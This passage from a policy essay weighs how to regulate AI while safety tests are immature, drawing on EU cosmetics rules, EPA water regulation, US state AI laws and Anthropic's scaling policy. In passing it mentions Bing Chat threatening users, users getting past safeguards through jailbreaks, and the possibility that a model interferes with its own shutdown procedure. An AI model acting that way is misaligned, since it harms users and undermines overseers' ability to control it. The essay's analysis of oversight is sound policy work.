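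Nemecek and colleagues argue that regulators cannot enforce a robustness requirement until shared benchmarks exist. They propose that, for sensitive uses such as elections, a watermark should remain detectable in at least 90 percent of marked content after routine edits, and the detector should wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of unmarked content. For critical uses, the figures would be 95 percent and 0.1 percent. An accredited auditor would check the results on a named set of tests.

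The limit on false alarms matters because people could use a detector to accuse someone. If 100 of 1,000 student essays came from AI and all carried a watermark, a detector that just met the first standard would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900, so about 91 percent of its flags would be right. If only 10 of the essays came from AI, it would catch 9 and wrongly flag about 10, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

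Nemecek and colleagues first compared existing watermarking methods on five outputs each of text, audio, images and video, using openly available models. For text and audio, the detectors found the watermark in 9 of 10 originals but only 1 of 20 edited versions. For images and video, they found it in all 10 originals and 19 of 20 edited versions. A larger test with 500 marked outputs per method gave a similar split. Even before any edits, Google's text watermark was detected in only 86.6 percent of outputs, below the 90 percent standard. When a second AI model paraphrased the text, detection fell to between 5 and 7 percent.

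Results also depended on the detector's threshold. In the larger test, noisy audio that failed at Meta's published threshold of 0.5 mostly passed at 0.127, the level the evaluators had calibrated to give about 1 percent false alarms. Without an agreed false-alarm rate, a company and a regulator could test the same watermark and reach opposite conclusions, much as the carmakers feared with the dummy.

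According to Nemecek and colleagues, the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content names no technique because none has all four of the properties in Article 50, and it leaves providers to use their own tests until common benchmarks exist. To act against a company with a weak text watermark, a regulator would probably have to show that a better one was feasible.

But the vague duty seems to have had some effect. OpenAI had developed a text watermark and withheld it. In 2026 it deployed one that applies in the EU and is opt-in elsewhere, which suggests that the law influenced the decision. However, outsiders must apply for access to the detector, so they cannot freely check how well the watermark works.

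Nemecek and colleagues do not want to postpone watermarking duties. Under their argument, a regulator needs a benchmark before enforcing a detection rate, but companies can start marking content without one. They note that laws routinely leave numerical limits to later rules, as the US Clean Air Act does for pollutants. They think standards bodies could adopt provisional versions of existing academic benchmarks within a year, with enforcement for high-risk uses following in two to four years.

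### Delaying penalties without delaying every duty

In *Chrysler*, the American court similarly struck down only the paragraph that specified the dummy and left in force everything that did not depend on it. Ford then argued that the seat belt requirement had no valid test for the front outer seats and that the whole interlock rule should go back to NHTSA. In *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973), the Sixth Circuit refused. Carmakers still had to install the belts and interlocks, and the belts had to meet an older standard for properties such as webbing width and breaking strength.

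The position's weakest point is that most of its arguments support delaying penalties tied to a test result much more than they support delaying every duty. It is unfair to fine a company for a score that another laboratory might not reproduce. But a company can know whether it ran an evaluation, kept the records and published the results, even if nobody has agreed on a pass mark. Austria followed similar reasoning when it proposed starting the EU's high-risk rules on time and delaying only the fines.

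The risk of false assurance is a reason to publish a test's error rates and avoid presenting a pass as proof of safety. The risk of locking in a poor metric is a reason to keep it out of the statute, where it would be hardest to change. Paperwork does count against reporting duties, but a better test would not necessarily make reports less work to write, so the burden is a reason to keep those duties small whenever they start.

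The case for waiting is strongest when a single uncertain test result would lead to a large fine or a blocked release. Even then, a regulator may be right to block a release if the possible harm is large enough. It could do so without fining the company for failing a test it had no reliable way to pass.

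## The case for fixed dates

With a fixed date, a duty will sometimes take effect before the tests behind it work well. Supporters accept this because they think an open-ended wait is worse.

Companies plan years ahead, and so do the authorities that have to hire and train inspectors. In cosmetics, for example, safety testing usually takes place two or three years before a product reaches the market, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Animal Testing Provisions* (2013). A company given only six months' notice of a ban on a type of test would already have products in development that relied on it. AI developers release models faster than that, but auditors and authorities still need time to recruit people who understand the models.

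A readiness trigger also gives power to whoever decides that the tools are ready. An official who never makes the finding postpones the duty without having to defend that choice, and this can go on indefinitely unless there is a long-stop date. With a fixed date, the duty begins even if nobody acts. Agency delay can also harm businesses. In a 1980 decision quoted in Wu (2025), a federal appeals court observed that such delay can deprive companies, their competitors and the public of "rights and economic opportunities".

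The most ambitious claim for fixed dates is that they get the tests finished sooner. If a duty waits for a test, a company that dislikes the duty has no reason to help finish the test. If the date is fixed, the company has to comply anyway, and a good test may make that easier. The EU's ban on selling cosmetics tested on animals is a good case for checking this claim, because it took effect even though the replacement tests were not ready.

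### Twenty years of dates for cosmetics

European law requires cosmetics manufacturers to show that their ingredients are safe, and much of the evidence used to come from animals. In 1993 lawmakers decided to ban, from 1998, the sale of cosmetics whose ingredients companies had tested on animals for this purpose. No validated replacement test existed, and the European centre for validating them was about a year old. Lawmakers therefore provided that the Commission would propose postponing the ban by at least two years if the replacements were late.

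| Decision | Start of the sales ban | Who set the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1 January 1998 | Original law |
| 1997 | June 2000 | Commission |
| 2000 | 30 June 2002 | Commission |
| 2003 | 11 March 2009 for most kinds of test, 11 March 2013 for the hardest | Parliament and Council |

The 1993 law named a date but worked much like a readiness trigger, since the Commission could keep moving the date while replacement tests were missing. In 2003 the Parliament and the Council took away that power, so any further change would need a new law. They also made the 2009 ban apply whether or not replacements existed. In 2009 the ban applied in full to tests for eye irritation, acute toxicity and genetic damage, although these had only partial replacements, as the European Commission (2011) reported.

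The 2013 date covered skin sensitisation (whether a substance causes allergies), harm from repeated use, cancer, harm to reproduction, and toxicokinetics (how the body absorbs and processes a substance). In 2010 and 2011, 39 experts reviewed the replacement tests for these. They expected the science for skin sensitisation to be ready between 2017 and 2019, and thought validation and official acceptance would probably take another three to six years. They could not estimate a date for the other four.

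The 2003 law required the Commission to put forward a proposal if this happened. The Commission considered postponing the ban by seven years, followed by another review. It also considered a readiness trigger, which would have dropped the date and applied the ban once a replacement test was officially approved. The impact assessment described the reasoning behind this option as "to let science deliver".

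In the end the European Commission proposed no change, and the ban took effect on 11 March 2013. Its *On the animal testing and marketing ban* (2013) said that another postponement would go against the legislature's political choice and could seriously weaken the determination to develop new tests. It also conceded that assessing safety entirely without animals "in some respects is not even close".

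### What happened to tests, products and enforcement

The Commission credited the dates with a great increase in validated tests, from 6 between 1998 and 2002 to 13 between 2003 and 2009. The second period is longer, so the yearly rate rose less, from 1.2 to about 1.9. Stakeholders on all sides, including the industry, which wanted the 2013 date postponed, regarded the rules as crucial to speeding up test development.

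There were also other incentives to replace animal tests. The Commission made about €238 million available for research into alternatives between 2007 and 2011. Some alternatives were also far cheaper. One cell-based cancer test cost €12,000 to €35,000 per substance and took weeks, while the animal test cost at least €1 million and took three years, so companies had reason to want the cell-based test even without a ban.

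*Current EU regulatory requirements for the assessment of chemicals and cosmetic products* (Pistollato, Madia and colleagues, 2021) lists skin sensitisation among the effects that non-animal methods can address. No single test is enough, according to the review *Alternative Methods for Skin-Sensitization Assessment*, so assessors combine several. This fits the experts' forecast fairly well. But they made that forecast when the 2013 date was already law, so it cannot show how long the work would have taken without the date.

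In the European Commission's worst-case forecast, which was based largely on industry data, 2,500 to 7,500 products would be lost each year, about 2.5 percent of the market. The Commission knew of no major harm from the 2009 ban, and it later reported that it had granted no exemptions under the cosmetics law. Exemptions were available only for widely used ingredients that raised a health problem and had no substitute, so their absence suggests that the ban did not create a crisis for established products. It is weak evidence about new ingredients that companies gave up on or never tried to develop, which were the main loss the Commission had predicted.

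The ban was also less strict than it sounds. Companies could keep using animal data from before the deadline. About 90 percent of cosmetic ingredients have other uses, such as in medicines or detergents, and the Commission considered that companies could rely on animal tests done to meet the laws on those products. The ban therefore most affected new ingredients made only for cosmetics.

Inspectors could enforce the sales ban without the missing tests. Each product must have a file containing its safety report and details of any animal testing, so an inspector can check whether the safety case relies on banned data. It is harder to tell whether a company did a test for cosmetics or to comply with some other law. A 2019 Commission report, which the European Parliament (2019) summarised, mentions one member state that found three breaches of the ban in hundreds of checks and asked the companies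 to correct them. This is encouraging but weak evidence of compliance, because companies write the files that inspectors read.

Companies also had a strong reason to want the replacement tests, because a company that could not show a new ingredient was safe could not sell it. Many AI duties would create the opposite incentive. If a law forbids the release of dangerous models and no test can identify one, a developer can keep releasing models and the regulator cannot prove a breach. A fixed date gives developers a reason to finish the tests only if they are worse off while the tests are missing.

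### How often agencies miss their deadlines

A law can set a date for companies to comply or a date for an agency to write the detailed rules. A compliance date takes effect automatically, but an agency can miss its deadline by doing nothing. If the companies' duty depends on the agency's rules, companies may then have no rules to follow when the compliance date arrives.

American agencies often miss such deadlines. Mastrodimos (2023) reports more than 1,400 missed statutory deadlines. *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines* (2015), a summary of research by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, found that agencies had met fewer than half of Congress's rulemaking deadlines since 1996. The full study, *Federal agency compliance with congressional regulatory deadlines*, cites a count by the liberal group Public Citizen, which looked at 159 rules with deadlines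 in 2011 and found that agencies had failed to complete 78 percent of the required actions. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, point out that agencies never issue some rules with deadlines.

R Street blamed agencies' missed deadlines on unrealistic dates and a lack of consequences. Agencies met almost 80 percent of the deadlines that courts set, which suggests that enforcement helps, although courts may also choose more achievable dates. Suing an agency over a missed deadline is not a reliable remedy. According to Sylvester (2024), some federal courts automatically order a late agency to act, while others treat the missed deadline as one of several factors in deciding whether to do so.

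Meeting a deadline can also lower the quality of an agency's work. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) treated deadlines as a way to control agencies that scholars had largely overlooked. It examined how deadlines relate to the procedures agencies use, how much the public takes part and how long the work takes, all of which are indirect signs of quality. An agency that skips public comment saves months, but outsiders lose that chance to point out that a test does not work. An agency with a hard deadline and no good test may settle for one it knows is incomplete, like NHTSA's first crash-test dummy.

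A legislature should be wary of setting one date for an agency to produce an AI safety test and a slightly later one for companies to pass it. If the agency is late or rushes, the companies' deadline will arrive with no test or a bad one. The risk is smaller when the law describes the duty in enough detail for companies to start work without the agency.

### Dates in American AI rules

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, allows extra time for its hardest duty, an annual independent audit. The governor signed the act in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires. The audits start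 on 1 January 2028 or, if later, 90 days after a developer first qualifies, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Existing developers and their auditors have about eighteen months from the signing to prepare. The audit covers compliance with the act's requirements for a safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Auditors can do much of this without a proven test for bioweapon assistance, by comparing records with written commitments, such as checking whether the company ran the risk assessments it promised.

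Judging whether those assessments measured the right thing is much harder, and auditors may still be unable to do it in 2028. The date therefore allows only roughly for immature tools. It gives auditors time to improve their methods, but it will not change if they are ready earlier or need longer.

The White House accord leaves far less time. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in September 2026, making voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and ensure that the models "do not access digital or technical systems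 in unexpected ways" (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

An auditor who starts in December may therefore have no minimum standards to check against for a month. Hiring early lets the auditor plan the work and learn how the company operates, but an auditor who helps write the standards would later be checking their own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this kind of conflict. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has an interest in stricter requirements, but is right that the accord does not define who may audit or what independence requires. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour.

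The accord's first deadline is workable mainly because it only requires companies to hire an auditor, which they can do whatever the state of AI testing. The quality of the tools would matter once the auditors had to reach a conclusion, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The January deadline is more demanding, but companies set their own standards, so a company with weak tests could set a low minimum.

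### What it costs to move a date

The main objection to fixed dates is that they slip when the tools are late. The cosmetics ban moved three times, and the EU's high-risk AI rules have already moved once. Once companies expect a date to move, they have much less reason to prepare. A company that spends money to comply on time may lose out to a competitor that delayed in the hope of a postponement.

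Changing a date set in law requires a new law. Someone has to propose the change and give reasons, opponents can object, and legislators have to vote. Supporters of fixed dates see the difficulty of this process as a safeguard, because a readiness trigger can delay a duty for just as long without any of these steps.

The cosmetics ban gives this view some support. When the Commission could postpone the ban by itself, it did so twice. After 2003, only the Parliament and the Council could move the 2013 date, and that date held even though the replacement tests were late. This is only one case, and by then the legislature had also shown that it would enforce a ban without them.

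The safeguard has drawbacks. A legislature may be too slow to stop an unworkable duty from starting, as the EU nearly was with its high-risk AI rules. Until the new law passes, companies have to prepare for a date that may soon no longer apply.

A public vote on delaying a duty also protects it only if enough people object. Anyone who wanted to move the 2013 cosmetics date would have faced an animal welfare petition with 350,000 signatures. Consumer groups objected to delaying the high-risk AI rules, but the Parliament approved the delay by a wide margin.

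## The case for starting with duties that do not need mature tests

The audits in Illinois can begin before the science of evaluation is settled because much of the work is comparing a company's records with its promises. Some researchers think lawmakers should start with duties like this one. They see no need to choose between regulating now and waiting, because many duties don't require precise measurement and some would produce evidence for building better tests.

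*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) separates substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The paper accepts that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But it treats the same lack of understanding as a reason to pass process rules sooner, because those rules make companies gather and share information.

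### What companies would have to record

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, let an independent third party do the same, and report serious incidents. They could also require developers to document their computing power, security measures and any shutdown procedures. None of these duties requires a pass mark or agreement on which danger matters most.

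One of their examples is Bing Chat, an assistant Microsoft announced in February 2023, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it. An incident-reporting duty could have given other developers and test designers that information.

Companies also have a reason not to create such evidence. Lawyers commonly advise them to avoid writing about dangers in their products, because an opponent can use the documents in court. Casper and colleagues would make the documents compulsory and let courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors, so that a company with thin records would look worse. This might work, but a company that expects a judge to read its risk assessment has a reason to make it as bland as possible.

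Incident reports could improve tests. If a model passed its red teaming and a user later got past its safeguards, the report would document a failure that the red teaming missed. With enough reports, evaluators could see what kinds of attack their tests don't catch. They still couldn't calculate the tests' error rates, because they wouldn't know how many other failures went unnoticed.

### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the demand for more evidence

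Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay rules they disliked. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print these statements next to one from the letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which.

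They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run the company's campaign to delay action and later turned against it. Green called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison shows that the argument is easy to abuse, but not that it is wrong about AI. Much of the evidence that the doctor asked for in 1965 already existed, since the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer. The evidence that AI models help people make weapons is much more mixed, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues showed. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one camp.

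One of their main targets is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), an article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors. Five of the 17, including a vice president at Meta and several founders of AI companies, had industry ties that the article did not disclose. A later note said that some authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. The undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but its argument has to be judged on its merits.

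Bommasani and colleagues ask for a high standard of evidence only when lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy". A duty to report incidents is hardly that, and their article itself calls for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether these measures should be mandatory, since, according to Casper and colleagues, the article gives regulators no particular role in them.

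The best reply from advocates of evidence-based policy is probably that reporting duties alone would not reveal the marginal risk of AI, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing computer systems. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants lawmakers to understand that marginal risk before they create new kinds of regulation. An incident report can show that a criminal used a chatbot, but not whether the same person would have managed with a search engine. To learn that, researchers need a comparison group, as in the two biology trials, and company documents don't provide one. Reporting duties therefore have to be combined with research to measure marginal risk.

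Critics can also object that reporting costs money and could lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues respond that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if the reports lead to stricter rules, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers. The first response is weaker for smaller developers, which have made fewer promises and have fewer staff to write reports.

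### Duties in California and New York

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against 15 goals. They judged that the European Union fully met nine and that the United States fully met only one, by having a government AI institute. State legislatures have since filled some of the gap.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks. They will have to report incidents within 72 hours and could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

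A regulator can enforce much of this with existing tools. It can check whether a company has published a framework, compare the date of an incident with the date of the report, and ask for records of any test the company promised in its framework. Suppose a company commits in its framework to red-team every new model for two weeks before release. If it releases a model after three days of testing, the regulator can show a breach without judging how well red teaming works.

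But a company that promises three days and delivers them has complied. Publication lets customers, journalists and competitors see that the promise is weak, and some companies will care. The laws depend on this pressure because they leave the choice of tests and thresholds largely to developers.

Incident reports have a different gap, because a developer can only report what it knows about, and someone who used a model to plan an attack would have good reason to hide it. A low number of reports could mean either that models are safe or that nobody is noticing the failures.

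### How a state-of-the-art clause tightens

Article 55 of the EU AI Act goes beyond a duty to publish by requiring tests to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

Suppose that when the duty began in August 2025, the best practical test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons was a set of written questions. A company that used it would have complied. Suppose evaluators then developed an affordable two-week trial in which novices attempt safe laboratory tasks with the model's help, and several companies adopted it. Written questions alone would no longer reflect the state of the art, so the company would have to do more, even though no legislature had voted and no official had declared the new test ready.

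Starting with duties that do not need mature tests suits a field in which tests quickly become obsolete. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) write that benchmarks used to last for years and now go from impossible to solved within months. They cite advice that a new benchmark is useless if the top model scores 80 percent at launch, and that the best models should start between 0.1 and 10 percent. A law that named a particular benchmark might be out of date before it took effect. El Filali and Bedar also recommend starting with small, imperfect tests and hardening them over time, which fits a duty that begins before the tests are mature.

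The same flexibility makes the clause hard to enforce. El Filali and Bedar point out that the Act makes evaluation compulsory without specifying what it technically involves, so providers have to work that out while experts still disagree. "State of the art" could mean the best method any laboratory has demonstrated, or the best one companies commonly use. The terms "standardised" and "state of the art" also tend to conflict, because the newest tests usually haven't been standardised yet.

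To penalise a company for using written questions instead of a laboratory trial, a regulator would probably have to show that the trial was better, that the company could have run it in time, and that experts accepted it when the company released its model. The company could hire its own experts to dispute each point. The American court that rejected the crash-test dummy because compliance would depend on an official's judgment would probably have objected even more to such a clause.

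The clause is easier to enforce in extreme cases. A company that runs no evaluation, or relies on a benchmark that every current model passes, fails to meet it under any interpretation. Regulators need something more specific for the cases in between, so the EU's code of practice matters even though it carries no presumption of compliance.

### Treating water for a parasite that nobody could count

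American drinking-water law has dealt with missing tests for decades. It normally sets a maximum level for each contaminant. But under the U.S. Code's *National drinking water regulations*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can require a treatment instead if it finds that measuring the contaminant is not economically or technologically feasible. Any deadline for regulating a contaminant applies to both options, so the lack of a test does not give EPA more time.

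EPA faced testing problems similar to those of AI evaluators when it used this approach for *Giardia lamblia*, a parasite that spreads through water as tiny, hardy cysts and causes intestinal illness. In *Drinking Water* (1989), a rule for systems that draw on rivers, lakes and similar sources, EPA explained that no method for measuring the cysts had a well-defined precision, efficiency or sensitivity. There was also no reliable way to certify laboratories, and an accurate count would have taken very large numbers of samples.

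The agency therefore required every system to remove or inactivate at least 99.9 percent of the cysts and 99.99 percent of viruses, aiming for fewer than one infection a year per 10,000 people. On a very bad day, river water might contain 250 cysts per 100 litres. Treatment that stops 99.9 percent of them leaves 0.25 per 100 litres, so someone who drinks two litres swallows 0.005 cysts on average. EPA's figures imply that each cyst has about a 2 percent chance of causing an infection, which makes the risk of infection that day about 1 in 10,000.

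EPA calculated that removing 99.9 percent of cysts would keep the risk that low for a whole year only if the source water averaged fewer than 0.7 cysts per 100 litres. At 70 cysts, a system would need to remove 99.999 percent. EPA made 99.9 percent the legal minimum and left the higher levels to guidance.

Some commenters wanted an exemption for water systems with clean sources. EPA accepted that some might not need so much treatment but refused, because no system could prove its water was clean enough. A history without outbreaks did not count as proof. EPA assumed that people would notice an outbreak only if at least 0.5 percent of the population fell ill within a month, so in a city of a million, almost 5,000 people a month could fall ill without anyone noticing an outbreak. A short list of reported AI incidents is weak evidence of safety for the same reason.

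Inspectors check things they can measure. One is the CT value, the concentration of disinfectant in milligrams per litre multiplied by the minutes it stays in contact with the water. Chlorine at 1 milligram per litre for 60 minutes gives a CT of 60, as does 2 milligrams per litre for 30 minutes. EPA published the CT values needed to inactivate 99.9 percent of cysts under different conditions. A system that does not filter its water must calculate its CT every day and may fall below the required level on only one day a month, according to J. J. Keller's *Disinfection*, a copy of the regulation. Systems that filter also measure how cloudy the filtered water is.

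EPA still issued the filtration rule late. Congress had set a deadline of December 1987. After EPA missed it, a group in Portland, Oregon, sued in March 1988, and EPA agreed in a court settlement to finish by June 1989. Choosing a duty that needs no test removes one cause of delay, but an agency can still be slow to issue the rule.

### The parasite that the rule did not cover

The rule was not designed around *Cryptosporidium*, another waterborne parasite. EPA expected filtration to give significant protection against it but admitted in 1989 that it did not know how well disinfectants worked against it. In 1993 a *Cryptosporidium* outbreak in Milwaukee made more than 400,000 people ill and killed 50, according to Wastewater Digest's *Cryptosporidium Standards Strengthened For Small Drinking Water Systems*. The outbreak is not a fair test of the finished rule, because it happened in the spring,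 before the late June deadline for systems that already filtered to meet the new requirements. But it does show the danger of relying on a treatment chosen for a different threat.

EPA then sought evidence. Its *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (1994) proposed requiring water systems that serve at least 10,000 people to generate monitoring data and give it to the agency, which is close to what Casper and colleagues want from AI developers. EPA later tightened the rules on filters because *Cryptosporidium* resists most disinfectants, as Environmental Protection's *New drinking water rules* (1999) reported. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2006) strengthened protection again.

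U.S. drinking-water law supports gradual improvement. It requires EPA to review each rule at least every six years, and any revision must maintain or increase health protection. A state-of-the-art clause also allows a duty to tighten, but unlike the drinking-water law, it does not specify who must reconsider the duty or how often.

### Work practices and limits at the edge of measurement

Section 112(h) of the Clean Air Act gives EPA a similar option for hazardous air pollutants. Where the agency cannot feasibly set or enforce a numerical limit, for instance because measuring the emissions is impracticable, it can instead tell companies how to do the work. For example, inspectors would struggle to measure the asbestos fibres drifting from a demolition site, but they can check whether the crew wetted the asbestos first. The section also requires EPA to switch to a numerical limit once one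 becomes feasible.

A substitute duty can become a way to avoid a harder one. In 2003 EPA issued rules for the kilns that make bricks and ceramics. For several types of kiln, it required clean-burning fuel instead of setting an emission limit, even though it had found in the same rulemaking that the type of fuel had no appreciable effect on emissions. In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the D.C. Circuit held that these requirements did not meet the conditions for work-practice standards in section 112(h) of the Act, and it struck them down along with the rest of the rules. An AI law could fail in the same way if it required companies to do something easy to verify that did little for safety. To prevent this, the law would need a condition like the one in section 112(h) and a court willing to enforce it.

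When a test works only down to a certain level, a regulator can set the limit at that level. EPA did this in 2024 for PFOA and PFOS, two PFAS chemicals. Its health goal for both is zero, but it set the legal limit at 4 parts per trillion, the lowest level that current technology can reliably detect, according to MG+M The Law Firm's *DC Panel Puts the Brakes on EPA's Attempt to Undo PFAS MCLs* (2026). The European Union's cap on total PFAS, by contrast, had to wait for monitoring guidelines.

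The limits on PFOA and PFOS are still law, although water systems do not have to meet them yet. Systems must finish their first round of monitoring by 26 April 2027 and comply by 26 April 2029, according to Pillsbury's *From CERCLA to Drinking Water* (2026). In May 2026 EPA proposed letting systems ask for two more years, until 2031. It also proposed repealing the 2024 limits on four other PFAS, but it is still defending the PFOA and PFOS limits in court against industry and water utilities. The D.C. Circuit heard the case on 18 September 2026, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, which recorded no decision as of that date.

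### How far the comparison with water goes

EPA did not need to count the cysts in each river because it knew how treatment affected them. A laboratory can add a large, known number of cysts to water, disinfect it and count the survivors. Few AI safeguards have effects that are this well understood. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, paraphrasing defeated Google's text watermark almost every time, so a rule requiring that watermark would achieve much less if people tried to remove it.

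Unlike *Giardia* cysts, people can also look for ways around a safeguard. Suppose an AI safeguard blocks 99.9 percent of attempts to get dangerous help, the same figure as in the *Giardia* rule. If each attempt has an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. That person can learn from each failure and share a successful method with others.

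Water engineers can combine treatments with some confidence because filters and disinfectants work differently. If a filter removes 99 percent of cysts and chlorine inactivates 90 percent of the rest, one in 1,000 survives. Two AI filters that each miss 1 percent of dangerous requests would together miss one in 10,000 if their failures were unrelated. If the same disguised wording fooled both, they would miss one in 100, as many as one filter alone.

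Some AI measures are easier to verify. A regulator could watch a company shut down a model during a drill, as a fire inspector watches an evacuation, and learn whether the procedure works. But the drill would not show whether the procedure would still work if someone inside the company, or the model itself, interfered with it.

The 1989 rule is therefore a good precedent for requiring an AI safeguard only where someone has measured how well it works, including against people trying to defeat it. The reporting duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are closer to EPA's 1994 proposal to collect data. But EPA made that proposal after it had already required water systems to filter and disinfect, whereas the AI laws require reports without first requiring a safeguard whose effect is as well known.

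## The case for stricter duties while tests are weak

In 1989 the EPA required every water system that drew on a river to treat its water, because no system could prove that it didn't need to. Some people want a similar rule for powerful AI models, requiring developers to add safeguards or hold a model back if nobody can show that it is safe.

A precautionary rule is the reverse of a readiness trigger. While tests are poor, it puts the burden on the developer until the developer has better evidence, instead of leaving the public to bear the risk as a trigger does.

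Supporters argue that releasing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than delaying a harmless one, because a company can still launch the delayed model but nobody can undo an epidemic. The earlier break-even calculation showed that blocking models on weak evidence can be worthwhile if the possible harm is large enough. The developer is also in the best position to find out whether a model is dangerous, since it has the model and the staff who know it, and it decides how much to spend on testing. If it may release a model whenever the evidence is unclear, it has little reason to pay for a test that could reveal a danger.

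Other laws already work this way. A cosmetics company in Europe cannot sell a new ingredient until it can show the ingredient is safe, and Congress has written strict automatic defaults into hazardous-waste law.

### Anthropic's policy in practice

Anthropic tried a voluntary version in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy's if-then commitments tied capability thresholds to numbered sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

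Anthropic's policy at first relied on tests chosen in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement for "an affirmative case" that a model was far enough from the thresholds, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. After the change, it had to justify using ordinary safeguards, and if it couldn't, the stricter ones applied.

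In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content) and tighter security against theft of the model.

Nobody has established whether Claude Opus 4 needed the extra safeguards. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that after more than nine months and a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If Anthropic had waited for a conclusive test, the model would have gone without those safeguards for all that time.

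Anthropic said it put the safeguards in place at reasonable cost. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get past safeguards), because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. He is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and much less from a few employees who might steal the model. That may well be right, but a company that sets its own duties can loosen them just before they apply, which it could not do if the duties were set by law.

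### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

When Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, it said that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and that evaluation science "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers" (Anthropic, 2026). In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available by the time slower studies ended.

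Anthropic had added safeguards despite this ambiguity, but the ambiguity had undermined another purpose of the thresholds, which was to persuade governments and competitors to act when a model crossed one. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher safety levels that it could hardly meet alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Better tests would have helped with the ambiguity but would not have made that level of security achievable.

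Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations still put the burden of proof on developers, who should make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophes significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and set public safety goals. It no longer promises to follow all the recommendations if its competitors do not.

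Anthropic would still delay a model that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, but only in certain circumstances. One is that Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Another is that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs.

Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps this structure but changes the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February, the threshold was the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic reworded it in April and again in July. A model can now cross it by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.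 To apply this second condition, Anthropic has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, which nobody can observe. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

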